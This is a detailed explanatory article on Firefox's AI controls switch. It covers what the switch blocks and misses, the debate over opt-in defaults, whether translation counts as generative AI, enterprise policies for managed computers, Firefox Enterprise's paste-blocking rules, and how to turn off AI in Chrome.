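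Leaving Google Lens image search out of the switch is harder to justify. A list of twelve AI-related preferences on Mozilla Support includes browser.search.visualSearch.featureGate, which controls this feature, but neither the April code nor the administrators' reference connects that preference to the switch. Mozilla excludes search engines because other companies control them, and Google does the image recognition here. But other companies also control the sidebar chatbots, which Mozilla blocks because Firefox provides the panel and menu items. The same reasoning would cover a Firefox menu item that sends a picture to Google.

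### Websites and extensions

With the switch on, Google's AI summaries still appear above its search results, and Meta's AI button still appears in WhatsApp. Both come from the companies' own servers, and Firefox only displays the pages. Users can also still open ChatGPT in an ordinary tab. Hidde complained about the summaries and the button on hidde.blog.

Firefox would have to edit other companies' pages to hide their AI features, as some extensions do. The developer hadesTTW promises that *AI Blocker* will block "all AI content on the internet", but the extension supports only six services: Google, Google Docs, Google Sheets, Gmail, Reddit and Twitter. In August 2026 it had 8,247 users, and 14 of its 28 reviewers had given it five stars while nine had given it one or two. It also needs access to the user's data on every website, which is a lot of trust to place in a developer for a small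 benefit.

Some extensions add AI to the browser. The switch stops them from using Firefox's own AI engine, but an extension can still send a page's text to a company such as OpenAI and show the reply. Firefox can't easily tell such a request from the extension's other requests. It could block the addresses of well-known AI companies, but an extension could get around this by sending the text through its developer's server.

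| What the switch leaves running | Where to turn it off |
|---|---|
| Semantic history search | Browsing history suggestions, under Search in Firefox's settings, or places.semanticHistory.featureGate in about:config |
| Suggestions based on intent and location | Suggestions from Firefox and from sponsors, in the address bar settings |
| Image search with Google Lens | browser.search.visualSearch.featureGate in about:config |
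| AI on websites and in search results | The website's own settings, if it offers any, or a different website or search engine |
| Extensions that use outside AI services | The extension's entry in about:addons |

No setting in Firefox affects how Mozilla itself uses machine learning. Enzor-DeMeo mentioned in his August essay that Mozilla relies on it to sort bug reports, for example.

### Blocking a feature and removing its code

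In the thread that stef opened, a tester named Apollo_01 asked whether "blocked" meant Firefox only disabled a feature or also deleted the software behind it. Apollo_01 wrote that if Firefox only disabled the feature, Mozilla should say "deactivated" and let people uninstall AI features as they uninstall extensions. Staff answered that blocking does more than disable a feature. Apollo_01 took this to mean that the "framework" would be removed too, and suggested calling it "uninstall" or "remove". The next reply didn't make clear whether blocking deletes the software.

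Most of the framework stays, including llama.cpp. According to Mozilla's documentation, Firefox stores downloaded engines separately from models. Mozilla's help page mentions only models being deleted by blocking, so the engines may stay on disk too.

Deleting the models matters more in practice than deleting the engines, because the engines can do nothing without the models. The remaining code uses some disk space and, like any code, could contain a security flaw.

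People who distrust Mozilla have a better reason to want the code gone. A later version of Firefox could ignore or reset the preferences that keep a feature blocked. If the code were gone, changing a preference couldn't turn the feature back on. But Mozilla could put the code back in the next update, so removing it would give only temporary protection. People who want lasting removal need a browser whose developers leave the code out, as the developers of some smaller browsers do.

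### What people meant by a kill switch

In January 2026, after a meeting about the design of Firefox's AI kill switch, Mozilla's Mastodon account for web developers, firefoxwebdevs, polled its followers on whether the switch should disable translation. The account said in *Firefox uses on-device downloaded-on-demand ML models for privacy-preserving translation* that staff were unsure. It described the translation models as "not LLMs" (large language models, the kind behind chatbots) and said that Mozilla had trained them on open data.

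The replies covered much more than translation. One person wanted Mozilla to move all AI into add-ons, and another wanted it to fix printing instead. The table compares some demands from that thread and stef's with what the switch does.

| Who | What the switch should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| tedstechtips | Cover all AI and machine learning, but let people turn each feature back on | Allows exceptions, but leaves out traditional machine learning |
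| An unnamed Mastodon user | Include machine learning unless the user unticks a box | Has no such box |
| Apollo_01 | Delete the models, the framework and the buttons | Deletes the models and hides the buttons |
| raymaccarthy | Remove all AI code | Leaves the code in place |

Hidde wanted both a switch and a commitment from Mozilla never to undo a user's decision to opt out, even if that person then misses a feature that its developers think is amazing.

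In December, Archibald described the switch as an option to "completely disable all AI features", which invited the broader readings. The switch falls short of that description because it leaves semantic history search running, which is an AI feature by most definitions. It comes much closer to meeting the February announcement's promise to block generative AI features. Mozilla seems to have recognised that the name "kill switch" implied too much, or at least stopped using it. When the Nightly test began, firefoxwebdevs introduced the new page as "AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch')".

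### Is translation generative AI?

Mozilla decided the switch should block translation. Its help page says Firefox uses "generative AI to translate pages", and Mozilla kept that wording in June. But in August, Enzor-DeMeo wrote that people valued "things like translation, which is machine learning", and contrasted translation with features that "felt closer to generative AI".

The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because Enzor-DeMeo also wrote that generative AI is a subset of machine learning, so translation could be both. But his contrast makes sense only if translation is not generative, or is less generative than the other features.

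The technical case for calling it generative is that a neural translation model produces text in much the same way as a chatbot. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, and the probability of each depends on the original text and on what the model has written so far:

P(translation | original) = P(w₁ | original) × P(w₂ | original, w₁) × P(w₃ | original, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the first word of the translation, w₂ is the second, and so on. With "prompt" in place of "original", the formula describes how a chatbot writes a reply. A 2017 paper on machine translation introduced the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Translation also fits Enzor-DeMeo's definition of generative AI as something that "creates new, often derivative content", since a translated page is new text derived from an old one.

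The case against grouping translation with generative AI is that a translation model has much less freedom than a chatbot. The original text determines what the translation should say, so anything the model adds is an error. Firefox's translation models can't answer questions or follow instructions as a chatbot can; they only translate. They are also small, whereas Mozilla's help page describes generative AI as using "large-scale models". A Mastodon user who doesn't speak Swedish and relies on the feature to read government websites asked why Mozilla was grouping it with "privacy nightmare chat bots".

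The case for calling translation generative is stronger. Size is a poor test of whether a model is generative, because the model that names tab groups is also small and clearly generates text. The Mastodon user's point about privacy is a good reason to treat translation differently from a chatbot, but it concerns where the model runs, not whether it generates text.

The phrase "open data" also does not resolve the concerns of people who object to how companies train AI. One person who replied to the poll followed the links from Mozilla's documentation to ParaCrawl, a collection of translated text taken from the web. According to ParaCrawl's website, the project does not own any of the text it extracted.

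The help page's classification is safer for someone who wants no AI. If Mozilla adopted its chief executive's description and moved translation off the page, the switch would no longer block it. Mozilla has shown no sign of doing this, and the administrators' reference still listed translation in November.

The classification matters more for future features, because Mozilla can add one it calls traditional machine learning even when the switch is on, without breaking a promise. So far, Mozilla has mostly defined generative AI broadly, as it did with speech recognition.

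### Linux Magazine's network test

Linux Magazine (2026) examined the switch in its August issue by recording what Firefox sends and receives. Quabeck (2026), in *Thin Line*, asked whether "Block AI enhancements" is really a kill switch and how well Firefox protects its users from trackers and advertising.

Quabeck ran a series of controlled tests and used Wireshark, a program that records the data a computer sends and receives over a network. Browsers encrypt most of their traffic with a standard called TLS, so a plain recording shows which servers Firefox contacts but little of what it sends them. Quabeck therefore decrypted the traffic as well. The study covered only Firefox, so it can't show whether other browsers do better or worse.

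Linux Magazine publishes the results only in the paid article. In the free introduction, Quabeck mentions uncovering "types of problems" that are not confined to one browser, but these may concern trackers and advertising rather than the switch. According to the introduction, the switch blocks six features, but that total counts link previews twice, and Firefox 148 had five.

Recording network traffic is a good way to test the switch on the sidebar chatbot and model downloads, which both use the network. The tester has to record the traffic while using each feature with the switch off, then try the same thing with the switch on. Comparing an idle browser before and after would reveal little, because most of the launch features send nothing until somebody uses them. The tester also has to identify any remaining traffic, since Firefox contacts Mozilla for updates and usage data whether or not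 AI is on. A network recording would miss searches of the semantic history database, because Firefox does those entirely on the user's computer.

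## Should AI features be off unless the user turns them on?

Firefox comes with the switch off, so it helps only people who turn it on. On a new installation, the features on the AI controls page start as Available, which means users can see them, but most do nothing until the user opts in.

### The default state and the mistaken reports

When Firefox 148 came out, several news outlets wrongly reported that it blocked AI features by default. heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* said the switch was "enabled by default", and Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* said AI features were "blocked by default and must be opted into". Readers who believed either report might have left the settings alone and been surprised when Firefox offered them Smart Window two months later.

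Mozilla's own instructions contradict heise online. Mozilla's help page and its guide to turning off AI features both explain how to turn on the switch that blocks them. A comment in Mozilla's settings code from April 2026 also gives "Available" as the default state.

The Tor Project's changes to Firefox also suggest that Firefox does not block AI features by default. In March 2026, Wilkes (2026), the Tor developer who posts as henry, set browser.ai.control.default to "blocked" in Tor's browser to hide some AI settings that Firefox would otherwise show. This change would have had no effect if Firefox already used that value by default. Wilkes also noted that the preference "does not provide global blocking" by itself, so Mozilla could not block AI by default just by changing the preference's starting value.

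Users have to opt in to most features, as Privacy Guides said, but "blocked" on this page means hidden. Dataconomy (2026) more accurately described the features as disabled by default, though its readers might not have expected to see buttons for them.

Some users made the opposite mistake and thought the features were already on. In *AI features seem to be opt-out instead of opt-in*, a thread on Mozilla's support site, a longtime user complained that an update had "automatically turned AI features ON". A reply explained that the features started as Available and didn't run in that state.

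Alt text for PDFs shows what "Available" means in practice. The default settings for Firefox 148 turn on the alt text tool but turn off automatic descriptions and the model download (Mozilla, *PdfJsOverridePrefs.js*, 2024). Mozilla had planned a less cautious approach for Firefox 130 in 2024, which was to download the model when somebody opened the PDF viewer if the alt text preference was on (calixte, *Load the image-to-text model when opening the pdf viewer*).

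There are exceptions to the rule that features start as Available and need an opt-in:

- Page translation has no separate opt-in, so a click on the translation button is enough.
- Automatic alt text counts as Blocked in versions of Firefox that aren't in English, according to Mozilla's code from April.
- Custom widgets, due in Firefox 162, stay out of reach until the user opts in through Firefox Labs.
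- On managed computers, an administrator can make Blocked the default.

Semantic history search, which isn't on the AI controls page at all, also starts without asking.

The opt-in is also Mozilla's policy rather than a technical requirement. According to a comment in Mozilla's template for AI features, a feature's default state "may be enabled or disabled", depending on its rollout and starting preferences. Mozilla could release a future feature that is on by default. The switch to block AI features gives users some protection against that, which they don't have if they rely on the default.

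### Does "Available" count as opt-in?

In stef's feedback thread, several people asked Mozilla to make AI features opt-in. Alarm-Siren, who hated AI and had turned on the switch to block it, kept replying that AI features were already opt-in because Firefox asks for permission first. They wrote that calling AI "'on' by default is just false".

Another user replied that Available was "about as bad as 'enabled'", because Firefox kept showing them AI prompts when they grouped tabs. Alarm-Siren's description is accurate for the launch features and should reassure anyone worried about privacy or processor use. But the other user is also right, because Firefox shows the prompt by default, and the prompt itself is the problem for people who are tired of companies promoting AI to them.

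Tony2077 had predicted this argument in stef's thread, writing that users would consider themselves opted in as soon as a feature was available by default. Tony2077 also asked whether moving a feature from Enabled back to Available would withdraw consent and delete the model, and why anyone would do that instead of disabling it. In the April code, moving alt text back to Available does both. This could suit someone who wants to stop using a feature without hiding it, but few people would guess that from the word "Available".

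The name of the switch also caused confusion. One user in stef's thread thought AI was running from the start and could "learn everything about you before you reach the off-switch". Alarm-Siren explained that no model would have run by then. The user thanked them, said the option had been unclear, and promised to look at the update again.

In *Is AI Block a cosmetic trick?*, Meem55 objected to the text beside the switch, which says "you won't see" AI enhancements or pop-ups about them. Meem55 took this to mean that the AI would keep running out of sight. The wording is accurate for an Available feature, which isn't running, but it understates what the switch does to a feature the user has enabled, because blocking also deletes the model. Mozilla could have avoided some of this suspicion by mentioning the deletion there.

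### What the critics wanted instead

PurpleRaccoon wanted Firefox to block AI by default. lele1 also wanted it off, with a single pop-up asking whether to turn it on. Another user argued that people should ask for a "permission switch" rather than a "kill switch", because "kill switch" implies that AI is on to begin with.

Lawnmowerman gave the best reason to keep AI features off by default. Many people have no technical ability, don't have time to dig through settings, or wouldn't understand what they found there. They are unlikely to find the AI controls page, so a switch there does little for them. Another critic called the switch a buried opt-out and said Mozilla should have built "an unmissable 'opt in'" instead.

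c0d3h4x0r proposed the most detailed alternative. A master setting would start at "NO", with the individual controls greyed out. Changing it to "YES" would make those controls usable, but each feature would still start as off.

That design deals with stef's objection to greying out the menus, because someone who wants only translation could choose "YES" and turn on just that. If new features were also off by default, that person would have the same protection as under Mozilla's design.

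Alarm-Siren accepted Mozilla's default but thought Firefox should ask new users to choose the setting when they first start it. samuelitooooo, who wanted AI off by default, also suggested using the first-start screens to tell people about the setting. After installing Firefox 148, Alarm-Siren was pleased to find some of their other suggestions in it, but had not checked whether it asked new users to choose. Mozilla's help page doesn't mention such a question and sends people to the settings, so Mozilla probably didn't add it at launch.

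| Design | Somebody who never opens the settings | Somebody who wants only translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's | Sees offers of AI features, but has to accept before most of them run | Turns on the switch, then restores translation |
| Blocked by default | Sees no AI features, including translation | Restores translation |
| c0d3h4x0r's master setting | Sees no AI features, including translation | Chooses "YES", then turns on translation |
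| Question at first start | Gets whatever they chose when they installed Firefox | Blocks AI, then restores translation |

Users who defended Mozilla's design mostly argued that nobody has to use the features. s_hentzschel, who wanted translation and tab suggestions, wrote that the new controls let every user keep the features they wanted and block the ones they didn't. Another defender called it selfish to demand that Mozilla move features into an extension just because some people don't need them. A critic replied that it was selfish to put AI in everyone's browser to save some people the two clicks it takes to install an extension.

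The critic's reply is good because "You can always change it" is an equally good defence of either default, at least for people who know the setting exists. The default matters mainly for people who don't know about the setting.

### Is the confirmation dialog a dark pattern?

Signez, who called the dialog a "scare screen", pointed out that Mozilla had already put the switch on its own page in the settings, so anyone who got that far presumably knew what they wanted. Signez also argued that blocking AI destroys nothing, so it needs no warning. PurpleRaccoon wanted the dialog to appear when people unblock AI and to explain how that affects their privacy.

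In the April code, the dialog appears only when someone turns on the switch to block AI features. Turning the switch off takes effect immediately. Only people refusing AI therefore face the extra step, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of the dialog.

But the dialog doesn't seem designed to make people give up. Mozilla highlighted and preselected the button that confirms the block, so pressing Enter should be enough to block AI. A dialog meant to discourage people would more likely highlight the cancel button. Users can also avoid the dialog by setting each of the launch features to Blocked, though that doesn't cover features Mozilla adds later.

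The dialog is also useful because it lists the features the switch will block. Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots may learn from it that they are about to lose page translation. The switch also overwrites the user's individual choices, so Signez was not quite right that blocking destroys nothing.

"Dark pattern" is too strong a term for a dialog that adds one key press and favours the user's choice. Showing no dialog when the user turns the switch off is harder to defend, because turning it off also lifts blocks on individual features. If losing choices justifies a confirmation, Mozilla should ask for one then too.

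### What research says about defaults

Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that defaults have a large effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, researchers described their meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option shifted decisions towards it by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, which the researchers put at 27 percent for a choice between two options.

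To see what that means, suppose people would otherwise split evenly between two options, and the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve. With an effect of d = 0.68, the expected shares are roughly:

share choosing an option when it is preselected = Φ(d/2) ≈ 63%

share choosing it when the other option is preselected = Φ(−d/2) ≈ 37%

Here Φ is the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. The default changes the choice of about 27 in every 100 people.

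Firefox has two defaults with opposite effects on AI use. The switch that blocks AI starts off, which makes people less likely to block it. Most AI features also stay off until the user opts in, which makes people less likely to use them. Somebody who changes nothing will see offers of AI but have little or no AI running. If Mozilla blocked AI by default, both defaults would discourage its use, since people would have to find the settings page, unblock a feature and then opt in.

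The 27 percent figure is an average across many subjects, and the effect varied between studies, so it can't be used to predict how many Firefox users would change their minds. It could easily be too low for this case, because people who never open the AI controls page keep whatever Mozilla chose without making a decision there.

In *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), the default had more influence when people had to decide quickly. When they took longer, its advantage was "trivial or nonexistent". The paper combines the results of four experiments, one of them with a nationally representative sample, and four pilot experiments.

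For Firefox, this suggests that the default matters little to people who open the AI controls page and read it carefully. It probably matters more when a prompt or dialog interrupts somebody who is busy. Many people would click through the confirmation dialog without reading it, and because Mozilla preselected the confirm button, they would get the block they had asked for. Many would also click through a question at first start, since people installing a browser usually want to get on with using it. Mozilla would need to leave both answers unselected to learn much about what people want.

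### Which default is better?

The best argument for showing the features is that people can't choose something they don't know exists. Adam Fishman's example in Techlore's interview, alt text for blind people, fits this argument. The person who inserts a picture into a PDF usually isn't the person who needs the description, so they have little reason to look for the feature. If Firefox hid it, blind readers would miss descriptions because of a setting on someone else's computer.

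The argument is sound, but Mozilla's default does little to help people discover this feature, because they must first enable it on the AI controls page. Somebody who never opens the settings is therefore unlikely to use it under either default. Blocking by default could still do harm, because the switch also appears to remove the tool for writing descriptions by hand. Mozilla would have to separate that tool from the AI feature before changing the default.

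Translation is a better example. A defender in stef's thread said it would be sad if Firefox became the only browser that couldn't translate websites without an extension. Someone who opens a page in a language they can't read needs the translation button immediately, and may not know Firefox has one. Blocking AI by default would also take the button away from people who already use it, unless Mozilla made an exception for them.

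The best argument for blocking AI features by default is that people who leave a setting alone haven't necessarily agreed to it. Users who dislike AI have to find out about the switch before it can help them, and until then Firefox may offer them each new feature. Those who want a chatbot generally know that chatbots exist and can turn one on.

Security is another argument for keeping AI features off by default. A commenter who works in security imagined a website that triggers a translation and exploits a flaw in the code that passes text to the model. Firefox normally waits for a click before translating, which makes such an attack harder, but a hidden feature gives an attacker fewer opportunities than one the user can start by accident.

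These arguments support different defaults for different features. Translation should stay visible because people can't plan ahead for when they will need it, and it runs on the user's own computer. The case for showing everyone a chatbot or suggested names for tab groups is much weaker, since people who don't notice these features lose little. Mozilla already plans to keep custom widgets in Firefox Labs until somebody asks for them, and it could do the same with other new AI features. Asking users when they first start Firefox would also help, but it would not reach existing users, including most of those who protested.

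## How can an organisation block Firefox's AI features on its computers?

An employer or school can't rely on the switch, because anyone using the computer can turn it off again. The person who wants to use a chatbot is often not the person responsible for the data. If a school secretary selects a paragraph about a pupil and chooses "Explain this", the pupil's details go to an AI company under terms that the secretary accepted but the school may never have seen.

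Organisations can block Firefox's AI features with enterprise policies, which are rules that an administrator can set and lock on every managed computer. Administrators can deliver these rules through Group Policy or Intune, two Microsoft management tools, through configuration profiles on Macs, or in a text file called policies.json. On Windows the file goes in a folder named "distribution" next to the Firefox program, and on Linux it can go in /etc/firefox/policies. Typing about:policies into the address bar shows which rules are active.

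### The GenerativeAI policy

At first, Firefox had no policy that administrators could use to block AI features. In *Disable Firefox AI*, a thread on Mozilla's support site, an administrator trying to turn off the chatbot through Group Policy found no setting for it in Mozilla's templates, and nobody replied to the post.

Mozilla added a policy called GenerativeAI in Firefox 144, according to its *Firefox for Enterprise 144*. Windows Report attributed the policy to complaints on GitHub from administrators and users about privacy, copyright and performance. It gave organisations a supported way to turn off several AI features months before home users got the switch.

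The policy had separate options for the chatbot, AI in link previews and AI in tab groups, plus one that locked the choices. On the ESR, only the chatbot option worked. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes for Enterprise* says that version 145 added an option covering all generative AI features and fixed a bug that left the chatbot's item in the right-click menu for pages when the chatbot was turned off by policy. Developers made much the same mistake with the switch in January 2026.

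### What the policy missed in version 148

The AI controls page listed five features at launch, and the GenerativeAI policy controlled only three of them. The policy had no effect on translation or alt text for PDFs, and it couldn't set the switch that blocks AI features.

Mozilla knew before the release that no policy could block alt text. The bug report *Ensure enterprise policy and locale/region restrictions are respected for AI Controls settings*, by sopsal, covers how the new page should treat managed computers. A tester tried Beta 148.0b9 with every GenerativeAI option set to false and translation turned off through an older policy, TranslateEnabled. Firefox blocked everything except alt text.

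The maintainer of Mozilla's policy templates, the files that administrators load into their management tools, called the gaps "a conscious decision". In *Policy templates for Firefox 148 and Firefox ESR 140.8*, the maintainer explained that covering everything would have turned off all existing AI and machine learning features, and that it was unclear whether organisations wanted this. The concern was reasonable, because a company that had used the policy to keep staff away from chatbots could have lost page translation after a routine update.

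According to Mozilla's enterprise release notes, however, version 148 extended the GenerativeAI policy to alt text and translation. The maintainer's note is more convincing because it came with that version's templates and included a workaround for alt text. Mozilla's reference page for the policy, *GenerativeAI*, also lists four preferences that the policy changes, and none of them is for translation or PDFs.

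In the meantime, administrators had to combine several settings. On 2 March, a Mac administrator asked in JevermannNG's *Mozilla Firefox* (2026), a thread on the forum of the device management company Jamf, how to manage the new page. Another administrator, Jared_Y, replied with a configuration that combined GenerativeAI with three locked preferences. Jared_Y warned that the settings had to go in a single profile, because Firefox ignored some of them when they were spread over several.

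That configuration may not have turned off translation. It locked browser.ai.control.translations, which determines what the settings page shows, but not browser.translations.enable, which controls the translation buttons. Jared_Y said the configuration worked, but Mozilla's recommended TranslateEnabled policy was the safer choice.

### How complaints brought AIControls forward

Mozilla's lasting solution was a new policy, AIControls, with an option for each feature on the settings page. mkaply, the developer who wrote it, said in bug 2019983 in Mozilla's tracker, *Introduce a new policy that maps directly to the AI controls*, that the policy would make things clearer, override the older policies and also control the switch.

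Mozilla withdrew the first version of the code after automated tests failed. The corrected version went into Nightly for Firefox 151, so under the normal schedule the public would have received it on 19 May.

A colleague asked whether the change was meant for version 150. mkaply said yes, then asked for it in version 149 too, which was already public, writing "I'm getting pushback from enterprise folks that this didn't make 149". According to the formal request, enterprises "really need this", and the risk was medium because the change renamed some functions in the AI controls code. Mozilla approved it for both versions.

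Mozilla released the AIControls policy in Firefox 149.0.2, before version 150 came out on 21 April. The complaints helped bring the release forward, which saved administrators at least four weeks. Mozilla also needed to add a policy for its built-in VPN, and mkaply argued for releasing the two together.

Organisations on the Extended Support Release (ESR) could not use the policy to manage AI controls until version 153, released on 21 July, because the previous ESR had no AI controls page. Mozilla stopped supporting that earlier ESR in the autumn. The current ESR still lacks some of the newer options. The speech recognition option arrived only in Firefox 157, and Mozilla lists the custom widgets option as unsupported on the ESR.

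### Blocking everything except translation

Suppose a school wants no AI in Firefox except page translation, which some parents and pupils need. Its administrator can use this policies.json file:

```
{
  "policies": {
    "AIControls": {
      "Default": { "Value": "blocked", "Locked": true },
      "Translations": { "Value": "available", "Locked": false }
    }
  }
}
```

`"Default"` applies to every feature on Mozilla's list that the file doesn't set separately, including the chatbot and Smart Window. `"Locked": true` stops users from changing that choice. The `"Translations"` line is an exception to the default, and because it isn't locked, pupils can still block translation themselves.

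On the AI controls page, a pupil should see the switch turned on but be unable to move it. Mozilla designed the page to show the correct state of any feature that a policy manages, but to disable its menu. The chatbot should therefore appear as Blocked with its menu disabled, while the translation menu works normally.

Mozilla doesn't specify on its reference page whether locking "Default" also locks every individual menu. Home users can turn on the switch and still unblock single features, so the administrator should check the result on one computer first, or name each feature and lock it separately. Mozilla names and locks each feature in its example for blocking just the chatbot and Smart Window.

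The school may also want to make an exception for alt text. AIControls, like the switch, appears to remove the tool for writing image descriptions by hand. Adding a "PDFAltText" line set to "available" should keep that tool, and the automatic descriptions would stay off until somebody enabled them.

The new policy, AIControls, turns off link previews entirely, as the switch does. When the tester used the old policy, GenerativeAI, to turn off AI previews, only the key points disappeared and ordinary previews kept working.

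### Which policy wins

The AIControls policy takes precedence over GenerativeAI and TranslateEnabled. If the school had turned off translation with TranslateEnabled and then added the file above, translation should come back, because AIControls makes it available. This might surprise an administrator who had forgotten the older rule, but it would be worse if the older policies took precedence, because the settings page could then conflict with the policy written for it.

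The result is less clear when the policies overlap only in part, a case mkaply's description doesn't cover. For example, an administrator might block tab group suggestions with GenerativeAI, then use AIControls for the chatbot alone, without setting "Default". Moving every AI rule into AIControls and deleting the old ones avoids this uncertainty.

Mozilla has kept the older GenerativeAI policy and added a Smart Window option to it in version 150, so existing configurations should keep working. However, the policy still can't control the switch that blocks AI features.

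### What AIControls leaves out

AIControls covers the same list of features as the switch, so it has mostly the same gaps. Administrators can close several of them with other policies.

| What AIControls doesn't cover | What an administrator can use |
|---|---|
| Google Lens image search | VisualSearchEnabled, since Firefox 144 and ESR 153 |
| Widgets on the New Tab page, such as the crossword | The Widgets option of FirefoxHome, since Firefox 156 and ESR 153.3 |
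| Extensions that use outside AI services | ExtensionSettings, which controls which extensions people can install |
| AI websites | WebsiteFilter, which blocks whole websites |
| Firefox on phones | No equivalent in Mozilla's public documentation |

Mozilla's enterprise release notes up to version 161 list no separate policy for semantic history search. An administrator could try to lock the feature's preference through the general Preferences policy, but that policy accepts only certain preferences.

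The largest gap is on phones, where eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2026) found that Mozilla documents only settings for individual users on Android and iOS, with no way for an organisation to enforce them. This is consistent with bug 2019983, where mkaply marked Android as unaffected. An undocumented method may exist, but an organisation can't rely on one.

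The gap can expose company data. Firefox users can shake an iPhone to summarise a page. An iPhone 15 Pro or later running iOS 26 uses Apple Intelligence for this, but on other supported iPhones, eWeek reported, Firefox uses a Mistral model on servers that Mozilla hosts. An employee with an older iPhone could therefore send an internal page to Mozilla's servers through a feature they can't use on their work computer.

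### Firefox Enterprise and pasted data

Blocking Firefox's own AI features doesn't stop people from opening ChatGPT in a tab and pasting in a contract. WebsiteFilter can block the site, but that also prevents harmless uses. Mozilla now sells a product with options between allowing a site and blocking it completely.

Firefox Enterprise is a separate edition of the browser with a management console that organisations run on their own servers. Mozilla announced it on 12 October 2026 and released the first version, 158, the next day. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Mozilla's Firefox Enterprise lets companies block shadow AI in the browser* that the console lets administrators allow, limit or block AI services and set different rules for different groups of staff. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval.

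Firefox Enterprise's main addition against shadow AI (employees' use of unapproved AI tools) is built-in data loss prevention, which lets administrators warn about or block pasting, uploading, downloading and printing on websites they choose. Mozilla's *Firefox Enterprise 158.0, See All New Features, Updates and Fixes* gives the example of a company that blocks pasting into unapproved AI tools while approved ones work as usual. Firefox makes these checks on the employee's computer, so it doesn't send the text elsewhere for inspection.

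A rule names an action, the websites it applies to and the response. The sample rule in Mozilla's *DataLossPrevention* covers pasting text into chatgpt.com and claude.ai, and works like this:

1. An employee pastes text into a chat on one of those sites.
2. Firefox compares the action and the website with the rule. If the administrator has also listed patterns, such as the format of a customer number, it looks for them in the text.
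3. If everything matches, Firefox warns that pasting work data into AI services may break company policy. With the rule set to "block", it refuses the paste.

If Firefox can't reach a decision, for example because the check times out, it blocks the paste by default. But if one of the administrator's patterns contains an error, Firefox drops the whole rule and reports the problem on about:policies. A typing mistake can therefore leave a site unprotected until somebody checks that page.

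Mozilla tested these rules in August on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. jmendez had Claude draft the test plan and had only skimmed it when posting it in *Add live support for ContentAnalysis and DataLossPrevention policies*. The plan includes pasting into ChatGPT in a tab that was already open when the rule arrived. A tester followed the plan and confirmed that administrators could add, change and remove rules without restarting the browser. An add-on supplied the checking engine for the test, because the console couldn't yet deliver it when jmendez posted the plan.

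The rules prevent careless leaks better than deliberate ones, because they cover pasting but not typing, and an employee can still photograph the screen. A rule applies only to the websites it names, unless the administrator applies it to every site.

The sidebar chatbot probably offers another way around a paste rule, because its suggested prompts include the selected text automatically, without any pasting. A company worried about this can block the chatbot with AIControls or turn off those prompts. Turning off the prompts requires Firefox Enterprise, where Mozilla also lets administrators replace all the built-in chatbots with one that the company hosts. Firefox then moves anyone who had chosen a removed chatbot to the company's own.

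Organisations can block AI features with the AIControls policy, which works in ordinary Firefox and the ESR, so they don't need Firefox Enterprise. Mozilla's product page, *Firefox Enterprise*, could mislead buyers because it lists "AI controls" under the paid edition but not under ordinary Firefox. Ordinary Firefox can also check pasted data if the company has a separate program for this. Mozilla's *ContentAnalysis* describes support for programs compatible with the system Google built for Chrome. A company that already has such a program gains less from Firefox Enterprise, which turns off its own rules when the program is active.

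Employees lose some privacy when a rule is triggered, because Firefox Enterprise records the full address of the page by default, according to Mozilla's *ContentAnalysisTelemetry*. The records go to the employer's console. Employees can't change this, but administrators can reduce or turn off the logging. Pogorelec noted that employees see a notice that their browser is managed.

Few organisations can have much experience with the product yet. It launched in early access, and Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox Enterprise* said that sales would focus first on France, Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

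## How can AI be turned off in Chrome, Edge and Safari?

People can turn off much of the AI in Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, but only through several separate settings. The AI features in Apple's Safari depend on Apple Intelligence, which a user turns off for the whole device. Of the four companies, only Mozilla gives home users one switch in the browser that covers its listed AI features and those added later.

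Six questions bring out the differences:

- Is there one switch?
- Does it cover features the company adds later?
- Does it delete AI models that are already on the computer?
- What happens if the user changes nothing?
- Does the user's choice survive updates?
- Can a home user do it, or only an administrator?

Google and Microsoft often rearrange these menus, so the dates below matter.

### The Gemini assistant in Chrome

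Gemini, Google's assistant, opens in a panel beside the web page and can summarise an article, compare pages or carry out a task in several steps. In August 2026, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, people had to opt in the first time they used it. Before they did, Gemini was much like a feature set to Available in Firefox.

Once the user opts in, Gemini receives more page content by default than Firefox's sidebar chatbot. Opening its panel shares the content of the current tab, and the user can add up to ten others. Firefox sends page content to a chatbot only when the user chooses a suggested prompt. Someone who asks Gemini for a recipe while a bank statement is on screen could share the statement too, unless they have turned off "Share current tab by default".

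That setting is under Settings > AI innovations > Gemini in Chrome. The same page has permissions for location, the microphone and letting Gemini browse for the user, as well as settings to hide Gemini's button and turn off its keyboard shortcut. Chrome Story's *How to Turn Off Gemini in Chrome (Side Panel and Page Sharing)* (2026) recommends switching off everything there, which hides the button and stops Gemini from reading pages. Users can't uninstall Gemini because it is part of Chrome.

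Parents can turn off Gemini in Chrome for children they supervise through Google's Family Link. On work and school accounts, an administrator has to allow Gemini before people can use it. Administrators control it with a policy called GeminiSettings, and Google's *Gemini in Chrome* says a change can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone.

Google is also testing a separate switch for Skills, which people save and run from the Gemini panel. Windows Report's *Chrome Is Testing an Off Switch for Gemini Skills* describes the switch in Canary, Chrome's earliest test edition. Turning it off should remove Skills and stop them running, even with other AI features left on. This would help people who want Gemini without Skills, but would add another setting to find for those who want no AI.

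### AI Mode in the address bar

AI Mode is a Google Search feature that writes answers to questions and adds links. Google has put buttons for it in Chrome's address bar and on the new tab page.

Guides disagree about how to remove Chrome's AI features. Pureinfotech's *How to disable ‘AI Mode’ in address bar and new tab* says they can be disabled only through the Windows registry, a settings database that few home users open. By August 2026, that was no longer true of the Gemini button, which users could remove by right-clicking it and choosing Unpin, according to Google's instructions.

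In July, Chrome Story's *How to Turn Off AI Mode in Chrome's Address Bar* (2026) described how to remove the address bar's AI Mode button without editing the registry. The user opens chrome://flags, a page of experimental settings, and sets "AI Mode omnibox entrypoint" to Disabled ("omnibox" is Google's name for the address bar). A second setting, "Search with AI Mode", removes AI Mode from the right-click menu.

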